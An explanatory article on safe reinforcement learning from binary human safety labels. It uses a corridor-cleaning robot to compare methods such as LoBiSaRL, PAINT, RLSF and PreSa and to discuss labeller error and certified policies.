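# Learning which states are forbidden by asking a labeller, and which policies the labels permit

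## Agents that must avoid states they cannot yet recognise

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by acting and collecting numerical scores for the results. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping such a system out of states it must never enter, even while it is learning. Leike and Reddy (2019), in *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours*, give two examples of such states: a mobile robot driving into a ditch, and a program writing an embarrassing email to its user's boss. They also describe the hardest version of the problem, in which the system starts out knowing neither how its surroundings work nor which states are unsafe, and can learn only from a person's feedback. People have limited time to give feedback, so they will never judge many of the states, and the system has to behave sensibly around those too.

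### A robot in a corridor

Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) use a cleaning robot as the running example in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*. It should vacuum a house efficiently without rolling off the staircase, running over electrical cords or sucking up its owner's possessions. We can simplify the house to one corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10. Cells 0 to 7 are level floor, and cells 8 to 10 are stairs. The robot starts in cell 0. Cells 1 to 6 each have a little dirt, and cell 7 has a large pile.

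The program that makes the robot's decisions is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment (by the usual convention this includes the robot's own motors and wheels). At each step the agent observes a state, here the number of the cell it is in, and picks an action: forward, back or stay. The environment responds with a new state and a reward, which is a single number. Say the robot vacuums whatever cell it enters and earns 1 for each small patch of dirt and 5 for the pile. Sutton and Barto, in their textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, propose that any problem of learning goal-directed behaviour comes down to these three signals, and that the agent's aim is to maximise the total reward over time, the return. (Strictly, the state ought also to record which dirt is already gone, since a state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. The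 corridor example ignores this.)

A policy is a rule for choosing the agent's action in each state. An episode is one run through the task, after which the robot returns to the start. The horizon is the number of steps in an episode. With a horizon of ten, the robot has time to reach either cell 7 or the stairs.

Cells 8 to 10 are forbidden states, and "forward" is an unsafe action from cell 7 on. The best safe policy goes forward in cells 0 to 6 and stays in cell 7, for a return of 11. The robot knows none of this at the start. The example is awkward because the dirt in cell 7 provides nearly half the available reward but lies one step from a forbidden state, so a robot that stays well away from forbidden states will never collect it.

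### Why trial and error makes the mistake first

Take Q-learning, a standard method. It keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$: the total reward the agent can expect if it takes $a$ in $s$ and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it corrects one entry of the table,

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big),$$

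where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, $\alpha$ is a learning rate and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the designers attach a reward of −1000 to a fall, every entry starts at 0, and $\alpha$ is one half. Until the robot has gone forward from cell 7, nothing has touched the entry for that action, and it still stands at 0. The first fall ends the episode, so there is no future term, and the entry becomes 0 + ½(−1000 − 0) = −500. The agent has now learned that the stairs are bad, and it has learned this at the bottom of them.

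Raising the penalty to a million makes the correction larger but no earlier. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) make the general point in *Trial without Error* that an agent learning only from experience, without prior knowledge, avoids a catastrophic action only after trying that action or a similar one. Learning from similar cases can make the problem worse, because "forward" has worked well in every cell from 0 to 6 and a robot that generalises will expect it to work well in cell 7 too. If the penalty is larger than any reward the agent could earn in an episode, it might in principle need only a handful of catastrophes to become reliable, but even that is too many if the first one breaks the robot or injures a person.

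Another problem with a smaller penalty is that the agent may risk it to earn more reward. Sutton and Barto describe a robot that collects empty cans, earning 1 per can and losing 3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it. Suppose a search brings in two cans on average, waiting brings in one, and a search on a low battery succeeds nine times in ten. Then searching on a low battery has an expected reward of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, compared with 1 for waiting. An agent choosing between the two will search even though the battery will run flat one time in ten, which is reasonable when the task is collecting cans.

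Researchers have tried to do better by separating danger from reward. In a constrained formulation, each action has a cost $c$ as well as a reward, and the agent maximises its expected return while keeping the expected total cost within a limit, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t] \le d$. If a fall has a cost of 1 and $d$ is 0.01, a policy that falls in one episode out of a hundred satisfies the constraint. In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) object that most safe reinforcement learning still allows some violations. Penalties, constraints on expectations and caps on the probability of a violation reduce visits to unsafe states without eliminating them, and even "safety critics", which are learned estimates of how risky an action is, need some exposure to unsafe outcomes to learn from.

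Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) observe in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* that nearly all of learning theory assumes an agent can recover from any error, which lets an algorithm try everything. Their "Heaven or Hell" problem shows what happens without that assumption. An agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and the agent has no way to tell them apart beforehand. Any algorithm therefore risks either missing the high reward by ignoring an untried action or getting low reward forever by trying it. To get past this obstacle, researchers assume that errors are recoverable, give the agent enough prior knowledge to avoid the fatal ones, or let it ask for outside help.

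A robot could avoid some real falls by learning on simulated stairs, or by starting out imitating a person who never falls. Saunders and colleagues consider both methods and doubt that either is enough. Simulating people accurately is infeasible for many tasks, and safety matters most in tasks that involve people. An imitator can stray from what the person would have done, and further training by reinforcement can bring back the dangerous behaviour.

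### Knowing it when you see it

One line of code would make the robot in this corridor stop at cell 7. A real robot receives something like a camera image instead of a cell number, and it is much harder to write down which images call for stopping, across all the staircases, cords and sleeping cats in all the houses where it might work. Bennett and colleagues give this as a reason for learning the safety rule instead of specifying it. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, add that many real constraints are partly subjective, such as what counts as an uncomfortable manoeuvre in a car, and that some concern a whole stretch of driving rather than a single moment. In their setting, both the cost function $c$ and the limit $d$ are unknown.

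People who couldn't write the rule can often still recognise a violation. The owner who could never describe every dangerous image can look at a picture of the top of the stairs and say that the robot shouldn't go forward. Saunders and colleagues rely on this ability instead of a formal definition of catastrophe. They count as catastrophic whatever the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Driving slowly while learning doesn't count, because it is only suboptimal.

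The person who gives these verdicts is called the labeller, though another system can also do this. Each request for a verdict is a query, and the answer is a label, usually "safe" or "unsafe". Bennett and colleagues think such labels are more natural for people to give than numbers. The labelled cases and their labels form the labelled set, $D$. The robot uses $D$ to learn a safety classifier, a rule that predicts what the labeller would say about cases the labeller has never seen.

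A classifier can call an unsafe case safe, which is a missed danger (a false negative), or call a safe case unsafe, which is a false alarm (a false positive). Suppose one classifier for the corridor rules out "forward" from cell 8 on. It is right about ten of the eleven cells, but its one error is a missed danger that sends the robot down the stairs. A second classifier rules out "forward" from cell 5 on. It is wrong about cells 5 and 6, but both errors are false alarms, and at worst the robot stops in cell 5 with a return of 5 instead of 11. The more accurate classifier is much more dangerous, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to which one to use.

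False alarms still do harm. A classifier that labels every state unsafe never misses a danger, but a robot that obeys it never leaves cell 0. False alarms also tend to persist, because a robot that never goes past cell 5 gathers no experience there to correct the error. Most classifiers output a score, so the designer can adjust the balance between false alarms and missed dangers by choosing the cutoff. Saunders and colleagues, whose classifier takes over from a person who blocks dangerous actions, suggest starting with a cutoff so cautious that it blocks a lot of harmless behaviour, then relaxing it until the agent can learn its task.

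### Choosing which labels to buy

Labelling takes time. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) cites a report that marking the individual speech sounds in a recording can take 400 times as long as the recording itself. An active learner chooses which examples to have labelled, rather than taking them at random as a passive learner does, in the hope of reaching the same accuracy with far fewer labels.

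For example, suppose the robot in the corridor knows that any danger begins at some cell and continues to the end, so every candidate rule has the form "forward is unsafe from cell $k$ on". There are twelve such rules, with $k$ from 0 to 11, where $k = 11$ means that no cell is unsafe. The robot asks about "forward" in cell 5 and learns that it is safe, which leaves $k$ between 6 and 11. It then asks about cell 8, which is unsafe, so $k$ is 6, 7 or 8. Two more queries show that cell 6 is safe and cell 7 is unsafe, so the robot has found $k = 7$ with four queries. A passive learner must draw both cell 6 and cell 7 to be sure, which takes eight labels on average if it draws cells at random without repeats.

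With eleven cells the saving is modest, but it grows quickly with the number of cells. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, works out the same problem for points on a continuous line. To find a threshold with error at most $\epsilon$, a passive learner needs about $1/\epsilon$ random labels, while an active learner can use binary search and needs about $\log_2(1/\epsilon)$, which is about 20 labels when the passive learner needs a million.

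Halving works this well because, under a threshold rule, one answer settles many other cells. Learning theorists measure the flexibility of a class of rules by its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of cases for which the class contains a rule matching every possible combination of labels. For thresholds it is 1, because a threshold rule can make any single cell safe or unsafe but can never make one cell unsafe and a farther one safe. If the rules instead allow a single unsafe stretch anywhere in the corridor, the dimension is 2, because no such rule can make two cells unsafe and a third one between them safe. If the robot allows for every possible pattern of safe and unsafe cells, the dimension is 11, and labels for ten cells imply nothing about the eleventh.

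The number of labels that passive learning needs depends largely on the VC dimension $d$ (unrelated to the cost limit above). Dasgupta estimates that coming within $\epsilon$ of the best rule in the class takes roughly $d/\epsilon^2$ labels. When the dimension is infinite, no fixed number of random labels is enough in general, so theorists who want guarantees, including Bennett and colleagues, work with classes of finite dimension.

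A more rigid class saves labels, but it can lead the robot to a wrong inference if no rule in the class fits. Suppose the owner leaves a cable across cell 4, so that "forward" is unsafe in cell 3 too. No threshold rule fits the corridor any more. If a robot that considers only threshold rules is told that "forward" is safe in cell 5, it will infer that "forward" is safe in cell 3 without asking.

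A learner that chooses which points to ask about can miss its own mistakes, even when its class of rules is reasonable. This problem is called sampling bias. In an example from Dasgupta, 90% of the data lie in two large groups at the ends of a line, with smaller groups in between. The first random labels probably all come from the large groups. If the learner then always asks about the point nearest its current boundary, it keeps asking about the middle of the line and never checks another small group that it has classified wrongly. Its error stays at 5% when 2.5% was possible, and more labels don't help. This is dangerous in a safety classifier because the unchecked group may contain a hazard, such as stairs.

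### What to ask, what the answers permit, and when to stop

The second question in the four-query search above was about cell 8, which is on the stairs. Someone with a floor plan could answer it, but a robot that learns from its own camera has no picture of cell 8 to show anyone until it has been there. Leike and Reddy make this objection to earlier methods of learning from human feedback, which ask people to judge what the agent has actually done, so the agent has to visit an unsafe state before anyone can label it. If the robot may ask only about cells where it has already stood, and moves on only after hearing that it is safe to, it has to ask in every cell from 0 to 7, which takes eight queries. It could instead make up cases to ask about, but they have to make sense to the labeller. Settles describes an experiment in which a learner composed images of handwritten characters for people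 to label, and many of them contained no recognisable character.

The labeller's answers can leave several rules possible, so the designer must decide which policies to permit. Suppose the robot has been told only that "forward" is safe in cell 4 and unsafe in cell 9. The rules with $k$ from 5 to 9 all fit these answers. Going as far as cell 5 is safe under all five rules, but going on to cell 7 is safe under three and ends on the stairs under the other two. A strict designer allows only policies that are safe under every rule that fits, plus a fallback policy such as standing still, and so gives up the pile of dirt until more answers come in. A more relaxed designer lets the robot continue if the risk is small enough, but must then specify how small it has to be and how to tell whether it is.

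Deciding when to stop asking is easy in the corridor. Once the robot has been told that "forward" is safe in cell 6 and unsafe in cell 7, only one threshold rule fits the labels. Even a robot that considers every possible pattern can leave cells 8 to 10 unlabelled once it knows about cell 7, because no policy it would run goes there. Camera images provide no such stopping point, because almost every image the robot sees will be unlabelled. Each query takes the owner's time, but if the robot stops asking early, it must either stay out of places that are safe or trust a classifier in places where nobody has checked it.

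## What a safety label says and when it can be trusted

The robot in the corridor can ask its owner several kinds of question. It can ask about a state, such as whether it may be in cell 8, or about an action in a state, such as whether it may go forward from cell 7. It can play back a stretch of behaviour and ask whether anything in it was unacceptable. It can also ask whether a particular moment came after a point of no return, when the robot could no longer save itself.

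So far these questions have had matching answers. Cell 8 is forbidden, so going forward from cell 7 is unsafe, any recording in which the robot does so is unsafe, and the point of no return is the top of the stairs. The answers no longer match when harm is delayed.

### Harm that arrives late

Suppose someone polishes the floor in cell 7, so that a robot that rolls into it slides on to the stairs whatever it does next. Every action in cell 7 is now unsafe, so the robot's last chance to avoid the stairs is in cell 6. But nothing bad happens in cell 7 itself, so an owner who sees a picture of the robot there may well call the state safe, and an owner who judges actions by their immediate result will approve of going forward from cell 6. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, describe the same problem with a car doing 100 km/h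 one metre from a brick wall, where even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action. They object on these grounds to the algorithm of Bennett and colleagues, which needs a known safe action in every state.

Suppose the floor is normal again, but the robot sucks up a sock in cell 2. The sock works its way into the brakes, and three hundred steps later the robot fails to stop in cell 7. A label on cell 8 is correct but doesn't help. If the owner labels recordings of a hundred steps each, she will label the last one unsafe and the one with the sock safe, because nothing bad happened in it. Sucking up the sock wasn't a point of no return either, since the robot could have stayed near cell 2 from then on and harmed nobody.

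Whether picking up the sock was an unsafe action depends on what the robot was going to do afterwards. A labeller who assumes that it will behave sensibly will say the action was safe, and one who has watched it head for the pile of dirt every time will say it wasn't. The designer therefore has to decide how far ahead the labeller should look and what behaviour the labeller should assume. (The state also has to record the sock, because a cell number can't distinguish a robot with working brakes from one without.)

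### Requiring safety until the end of the episode

Wachi and colleagues let the labeller judge single actions and make the algorithm look ahead. Their algorithm is called LoBiSaRL, for long-term binary-feedback safe reinforcement learning. A label $g(s,a)$ is 1 if action $a$ is safe in state $s$ and 0 if it is unsafe. At every step $t$ of an episode that ends at step $T$, the agent must satisfy

$$\Pr\{g(s_\tau,a_\tau)=1 \text{ for every } \tau \text{ from } t \text{ to } T\} \ge 1-\delta .$$

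An agent that checks only its current action can satisfy the requirement for that action and still reach a state with no safe actions.

LoBiSaRL predicts labels with a generalised linear model. The designer describes each state-action pair by a list of numerical features $\phi(s,a)$, the algorithm learns a weight for each feature, and an S-shaped curve $\mu$ turns the weighted sum $f(s,a)$ into the probability that the pair is safe. If the sum stays above a threshold $z$ for $n$ more steps, the chance that all $n$ actions are safe is at least $\mu(z)^n$. (The theorem as printed has $1-\mu(z)$ in place of $\mu(z)$, which contradicts the model's definitions.) For a 99% chance of getting through fifty steps safely, each action must be safe with a probability of about 0.9998.

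The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- The generalised linear model is correct for the features that the designer chose.
- The curve $\mu$ is smooth and never goes flat in the relevant range, since labels would reveal almost nothing about the weights there.
- Similar state-action pairs have similar features.
- The designer knows a cautious policy that changes the state by at most $\bar d$ per step, and other policies can change it faster only in proportion to how far they depart from the cautious one. For a car, this might be driving at a low constant speed.

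With these assumptions, LoBiSaRL calculates a pessimistic estimate $\ell(s_t,a_t)$ of the weighted sum for the present action. It makes one estimate from the labels, with a margin that shrinks as they accumulate, and another from the smoothness assumptions, and uses whichever is higher. It then subtracts the most that the sum could fall by the end of the episode, and requires

$$\ell(s_t,a_t) - L_1\Big\{L_2(T-t) + (L_3-1)x_t + L_3\sum_{\tau=t+1}^{T-1}x_\tau + x_T\Big\} \ge z .$$

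Here $x_t$ is how far the agent departs from the cautious policy at step $t$, and $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ are constants that come from the smoothness assumptions. The first term in the braces is the drift that even the cautious policy can't prevent, the second accounts for the present action, and the rest account for later ones. If standing still keeps the robot where it is, $\bar d$ is zero and the first term disappears. But $\bar d$ has to hold in every state, so if even one cell is polished, the algorithm has to allow for a slide at every step, everywhere in the corridor.

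Wachi and colleagues tested LoBiSaRL on 100 randomly generated 20-by-20 grids, with episodes of 50 steps and an agent that moved in its intended direction 80% of the time. LoBiSaRL took no unsafe actions and earned 76% of the reward of an agent that ignored safety. An agent that checked only its current action earned 86% but averaged 3.3 unsafe actions, and the agent that ignored safety averaged 26.8. The test favoured LoBiSaRL in one respect, because the safety rule in each grid was itself a generalised linear model, which made the method's first assumption true by construction.

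### Finding the point of no return by halves

LoBiSaRL predicts what will happen later from labels on single actions. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues instead ask the labeller directly whether a state is irreversible, meaning that the agent can't get back from it to where it began without outside help. Their examples include a robot arm that has knocked an object off the table and a simulated cheetah that has flipped onto its back.

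Once a trajectory, which is the sequence of states and actions in one run, reaches an irreversible state, every later state is also irreversible. A trajectory therefore consists of a reversible part followed by an irreversible part, which may be empty. The PAINT algorithm finds the boundary by binary search. It asks the labeller about the midpoint, infers the labels of all the states before it if it is reversible or after it if it is not, and repeats the process on the remaining states. A trajectory of length $T$ takes about $\log_2 T$ queries, so a thousand steps take about ten.

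The agent trains a classifier on the labels and requests a reset when the classifier predicts that it is probably stuck. It learns to avoid transitions into irreversible states because they receive a lower reward than any in the task. The person answers the queries when they come to do the reset. In a maze with trenches, PAINT labelled 200,000 states with about 3,260 queries, or roughly eight for each 500-step episode. In the cheetah task it used about 8,750 queries, compared with 3 million for a method that needs a label at every step. In two object-handling tasks it asked for 80 and 124 resets, about one for every 25,000 steps.

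Binary search is valid only if the labels along a trajectory change at most once, from safe to unsafe. Reversibility labels meet this condition as long as nobody rescues the agent partway, which is why PAINT searches only the behaviour since the last reset. Ordinary safety labels often don't meet it. Suppose the robot runs over an electrical cord at step 300 of 1,000 and drives on. The owner looks at step 500 and sees nothing wrong, so the search marks the first 500 steps as safe, including step 300. The robot could instead ask whether anything unacceptable has happened by step 500. That answer changes at most once, but the owner has to watch the first 500 steps to give it, and the search finds only the first violation.

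Irreversible states are also not the same as forbidden ones. A robot wedged under the sofa is stuck but has done no harm, while a robot that has run over a cat can usually still drive back to cell 0. PAINT also learns about irreversible states partly by entering them, which is tolerable if someone can pick the mug up off the floor but unacceptable if the agent must never enter the state.

### One label for a whole stretch

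If labels can switch back and forth, a labeller can save effort by giving a single label to a whole stretch of behaviour. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) use this approach in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*. Their algorithm, RLSF (reinforcement learning from safety feedback), runs its current policy, shows some of the trajectories to a labeller, learns a safety classifier from the labels, uses it to improve the policy, and repeats. The labeller watches a whole trajectory, then divides it into segments of length $k$ and labels a segment unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Chirra and colleagues prefer this rule because they expect people to be less consistent when counting unsafe states or relying on an overall impression.

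The labels don't show which state was at fault, so the classifier has to work that out. If $p(s,a)$ is its estimate of the probability that a pair is safe, the probability that a whole segment is safe is the product of the estimates,

$$p(\text{segment is safe}) = \prod_{t=i}^{j} p(s_t,a_t).$$

The natural way to train the classifier is by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting its estimates to make the observed labels as probable as possible. This fails on long segments. If the classifier gives each of 500 pairs a 99% chance of being safe, it gives the whole segment less than a 1% chance of being safe. An "unsafe" label then produces hardly any correction, because the classifier already gave that label a probability above 99%, even though it has not identified which pair was responsible. When Chirra and colleagues tried this kind of training, the corrections either vanished or became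 extremely large.

They therefore use a surrogate loss, a substitute measure of error that is easier to minimise. For an unsafe segment, it replaces $1-\prod p$ with $\prod(1-p)$, which amounts to treating every pair in the segment as unsafe. The task becomes ordinary classification with some wrong labels. The surrogate is never smaller than the original loss, so reducing it also puts a ceiling on the original. Its best solution is

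$$p^* = \frac{G}{G+B},$$

where $G$ and $B$ measure how often the pair appears in safe and unsafe segments. RLSF treats a pair as unsafe if $p^*$ is below one half. A truly unsafe pair never appears in a safe segment, so RLSF always catches it. A safe pair causes a false alarm if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

For example, suppose the robot makes ten runs, the owner gives each run one label, and the classifier judges cells rather than actions. Four runs go down the stairs and are unsafe. Of the six safe runs, three end in cell 7 and three in cell 4. Cells 0 to 4 appear in six safe runs and four unsafe ones, so the classifier calls them safe. Cells 5 to 7 appear in three safe runs and four unsafe ones, so it calls them unsafe, and the robot leaves the pile of dirt uncollected. Shorter segments reduce the problem, but only labels on single steps are certain to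 remove it.

Since the errors all go in this direction, the inferred cost of a policy is never less than its true cost. Chirra and colleagues conclude that any policy whose inferred cost is within the limit has a true cost within it too. Their proof assumes that every state-action pair appears in the feedback. For a pair that never appears, the formula gives zero divided by zero. The neural network used in place of the formula will still produce a number, but the theorem is no reason to trust it. A later section discusses the general problem of coverage.

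These false alarms can persist, as they did for the robot that never went past cell 5. When Chirra and colleagues kept feedback from only about the last two rounds, the policies became too cautious, and they suspect that persistent false alarms were part of the reason. Raising the cost limit slightly to compensate improved performance in one task, but the guarantee is lost if the increase is larger than the overestimate.

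#### Asking only about novel behaviour

RLSF saves more effort by asking only about novel trajectories, which contain at least a set number of states that have never appeared in the feedback. Sensor readings rarely repeat exactly, so RLSF compares states by a short binary code. It multiplies the readings by a random matrix and keeps only the signs, which tends to give similar states the same code. The number of queries falls on its own as the agent reaches fewer new states. In one comparison, this rule used about 1,950 queries and learned better than rules with a budget of 2,000 that picked trajectories at random or picked those whose classifications were least certain. A coarse code could be dangerous, however, because if the top of the stairs has the same code as the level floor, reaching it won't count as novel.

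#### Results

Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, and in related simulators. They compared it with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm that received the true costs. In the Circle tasks, the robot must stay between two boundaries, and the safety measure is the share of steps it spends outside them. In the Goal and Push tasks, it must avoid obstacles and keep the total cost within a limit. The label counts below are the number of trajectories shown multiplied by the number of segments in each.

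| Task | Labels used | RLSF: return and safety | True costs known: return and safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | about 890 | 36.4, 1.9% violations | 45.3, 0.4% violations |
| Car Circle | about 1,060 | 9.4, 0.5% violations | 14.3, 0.8% violations |
| Point Goal | about 7.9 million | 24.7, cost 35.1 (limit 40) | 26.2, cost 34.2 |
| Car Goal | about 3.9 million | 24.3, cost 41.3 (limit 40) | 27.4, cost 41.7 |
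| Point Push | about 6.4 million | 2.7, cost 30.5 (limit 35) | 6.0, cost 26.1 |

RLSF's safety results are close to those of an algorithm that knows the costs, but the number of labels it needs varies greatly between tasks. One label per episode was enough in the Circle tasks. In Goal and Push, the obstacles are small and the robot touches them only briefly, so RLSF needed a label for every step. A script provided the labels. A person giving one every second without a break would need three months for Point Goal.

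The driving tests covered a blocked road, a lane change and overtaking into oncoming traffic. They also needed a label for every step, because an untrained driver was so dangerous that a labeller would have had to mark every long segment unsafe. With roughly 290,000 to 620,000 labels per scenario, RLSF was about as safe as PPO-Lagrangian with the true costs, and it violated the safety constraints far less than an agent trained on reward alone.

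Labels collected for one robot may help train another. Chirra and colleagues trained a classifier on data from a simple robot, excluding readings about the robot's own body, and then used it to train a four-legged robot with no new labels. In the Circle task, the four-legged robot had a return of 2.0 and violations in 0.2% of steps, compared with 2.7 and 0.6% when it trained on the true costs.

### Labels on recordings

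RLSF keeps running new policies to get more behaviour for people to label, and some of that behaviour is unsafe. Offline learning avoids this by using only existing recordings. *SafeMIL* (2025) applies multiple-instance learning, in which each label covers a collection of items, here a trajectory, and a bad label means that at least one item is bad. The method infers which state-action pairs are risky from a few trajectories marked as non-preferred and many unlabelled ones, then uses this to find better behaviour to imitate among the unlabelled trajectories.

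*Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) presents PreSa, a method that trains the policy directly on the labels, without a safety classifier. For each pair of recorded segments, a person decides which one does the task better and, separately, whether each is safe ($y=+1$) or unsafe ($y=-1$). PreSa gives each segment a score $\psi$, which is higher the more the new policy favours the segment's actions compared with a reference policy. It then calculates $\text{sigmoid}(y(\psi - z))$, where $z$ is a reference level. This quantity is close to 1 when the policy favours a safe segment or avoids an unsafe one. Training fits the task preferences while keeping the average of this quantity above a chosen level $\delta$.

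Averaging weakens the constraint. Gong and colleagues first define acceptable policies as those that reach $\delta$ on every segment, but they train with a constraint on the mean, so a policy can do badly on a few unsafe segments and make up for it on many others. They also prove that the mean over $N$ recorded segments is close to the mean over new segments from the same source, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$ for a fixed confidence level and a suitably limited class of policies. This doesn't support their conclusion that a policy that looks safe in training will very probably stay safe in use, because a new policy may visit states that the recordings never show.

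In tests with 10,000 pairs and computer-generated labels, PreSa had an average cost of 0.78 on Safety Gym tasks, where a cost above 1 counts as unsafe. An earlier method that first learns separate models of reward and cost averaged 1.5. PreSa still exceeded the limit in three of the ten Safety Gym tasks whose results were reported individually. In a drone task, raising $\delta$ from 0.55 to 0.95 cut the cost from 2.21 to 0.72, while the reward fell only from 0.60 to 0.54.

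Gong and colleagues also used human labels for two simulated driving tasks and had people judge the resulting behaviour without knowing which method produced it. The judges called 85% of PreSa's runs safe, compared with 63% for the earlier method and 77% for a policy trained on a single preference that mixed safety with task performance. This is some evidence for asking about safety separately, though the sample was small, with ten runs per method from each of three training seeds.

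A binary label on a long stretch also does not show how bad the stretch was. Li and colleagues show that this matters when the agent has to keep its average cost within a limit and people compare whole runs and label each one safe or unsafe. The usual Bradley–Terry model, which turns differences in cost into probabilities of preference, learns the order of the runs well but can get the amounts wrong. Suppose nine runs have a cost of 0 and one has a cost of 50, because its first collision led to many others, so the average is 5. A model that gives the bad run a cost of 10 has the order right but an average of 1, so a policy that breaks a limit of 2 would appear to meet it. Li and colleagues add a "dead zone", which pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs past a positive margin instead of just past the limit. They prove that this makes high estimates more common than ordinary training does.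 The designer still has to find a margin that matches the real costs.

### When the labeller is wrong

Computer programs supplied the labels in most of these experiments, so the results provide little evidence about how often people label safety wrongly. Saunders and colleagues found that people made such mistakes with the video game *Road Runner*. People can also disagree about a label without anyone being clearly mistaken.

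Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, asked 100 volunteers to watch nine videos of a simulated agent and decide whether and when they would stop it. Each video lasted 5,000 steps and contained at most one collision. The plotted stopping times, which include a model's predictions as well as the volunteers' choices, span about 600 steps in one video and about 2,500 in another. An agent that took every stop literally would learn very different rules from different people. For instance, if a cautious owner stopped a robot in cell 5, the robot would conclude that cell 5 is dangerous.

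Poletti and colleagues instead treat a stop as a sign of danger ahead. In their model, the probability that a person stops the agent in state $s$ is

$$P(\text{stop}\mid s,\pi) = 1-\exp\Big(-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\pi\Big]\Big),$$

where $c$ is the danger of each action, and larger values of $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ describe a more cautious person. The formula includes the policy $\pi$ that the person believes the agent is following, which was also what decided whether picking up the sock was unsafe. The agent works backwards from the stops to estimate $c$. The model's predictions came close to the volunteers' median stopping time in three of the four videos plotted. This is a fairly lenient test, because Poletti and colleagues tried several values of $\gamma$ and counted a match with any of them.

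Random mistakes do the most damage when an algorithm draws many conclusions from each answer. If an owner answers 5% of queries wrongly and PAINT needs ten answers to search a thousand steps, the chance that all ten are right is about 60%. One early mistake can mislabel hundreds of steps. Having three people answer each query and taking the majority answer triples the labour, but it reduces the error rate to about 0.7% and raises the chance that all ten answers are right to 93%, assuming the three people make mistakes independently.

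RLSF treats a pair as unsafe whenever the pair appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones. This works like a majority vote, so correct labels outvote an occasional wrong "safe" label on a hazard if the hazard comes up often enough. But asking only about novel trajectories makes this correction less likely, because a hazard no longer counts as novel after its first label, right or wrong, and the agent may not ask about it again.

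A simple majority also counts a careless labeller's answer as much as a careful one's. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) estimates each labeller's reliability during training and weights the answers accordingly. Its four simulated labellers give the right answer 90%, 80%, 60% and 30% of the time. Suppose the first calls an action unsafe and the other three call it safe. A simple majority would label the action safe. But the fourth labeller is wrong more often than right, so their "safe" is evidence that the action is unsafe. These four answers have a probability of 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.050 if the action is unsafe and 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.014 if it is safe. If safe and unsafe were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the action is unsafe is 78%.

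In a small Pac-Man game, an agent that assumed its labeller was right 80% of the time learned poorly when the labeller's true accuracy was different, while one that estimated the accuracy did well throughout. Erskine and colleagues also tested the method on simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, where the agent asked for feedback on the decisions it was least sure about. The adult patient's blood glucose stayed in the healthy range 89% of the time, compared with 80% when the agent asked about random decisions and 61% with no feedback. The labellers in these tests judged whether an action was the best one available, not whether it was safe.

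Neither repetition nor weighting helps if all the labellers miss the same thing. If the robot's camera doesn't show the cable behind the door, everyone who relies on the picture will call the state safe, and their agreement will make the label look reliable. Weighting can make matters worse, because a method that estimates reliability partly from agreement will tend to give less weight to the one person who knows about the cable. A picture of cell 7 doesn't show the sock in the brakes either. To catch either hazard, the designer has to show the labeller something else, such as a wider view of the hall or a reading from the brakes.

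## How the labelled set determines which policies may run

Even if the owner can see everything she needs to and all her answers are correct, she will have labelled only a few cells, so the robot needs some way to decide what those labels allow it to do. Bennett and colleagues let a policy run only if everything it does is safe under every safety rule that fits the labels.

### From labels to certified policies

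The test starts from a class $\mathcal{F}$ of candidate safety rules. A rule $f$ gives each state-action pair the value 1 for safe or −1 for unsafe, and the labeller answers according to the true rule $f^*$. In the corridor, $\mathcal{F}$ contains the twelve threshold rules from before. Each makes "forward" unsafe from cell $k$ on and "stay" and "back" safe everywhere. The labelled set $D$ is a list of triples $(s,a,c)$, where $c$ is the label for action $a$ in state $s$.

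The version space is the set of rules that fit all the labels:

$$\mathcal{V}(D)=\{f\in\mathcal{F} : f(s,a)=c \text{ for every } (s,a,c)\in D\}.$$

These rules can still differ about states that nobody has labelled. For each action $a$, the region of disagreement contains the states where they do:

$$\mathrm{RD}^a(D)=\{s : f(s,a)\neq f'(s,a) \text{ for some } f,f'\in\mathcal{V}(D)\}.$$

Both sets come from active learning. In 1994 Cohn, Atlas and Ladner proposed an algorithm, now called CAL, that requests a label only if it can't deduce the answer from earlier ones. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes this as the least we could expect of an active learner, because CAL avoids pointless queries but doesn't search for informative ones.

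Bennett and colleagues carry the idea over from labels to policies. Let $\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f)$ be the policies that would be safe if $f$ were the true rule, meaning those whose action is safe under $f$ in every state, plus the fallback policy. The certified policies are the ones that pass under every rule in the version space:

$$\Pi(D)=\bigcap_{f\in\mathcal{V}(D)}\Pi_{\text{safe}}(f).$$

"Every state" includes states that the policy would never visit. This makes no difference in the corridor, where a policy can always choose "stay". But if one rule in the version space leaves some state with no safe action, no ordinary policy can pass, so only the fallback remains.

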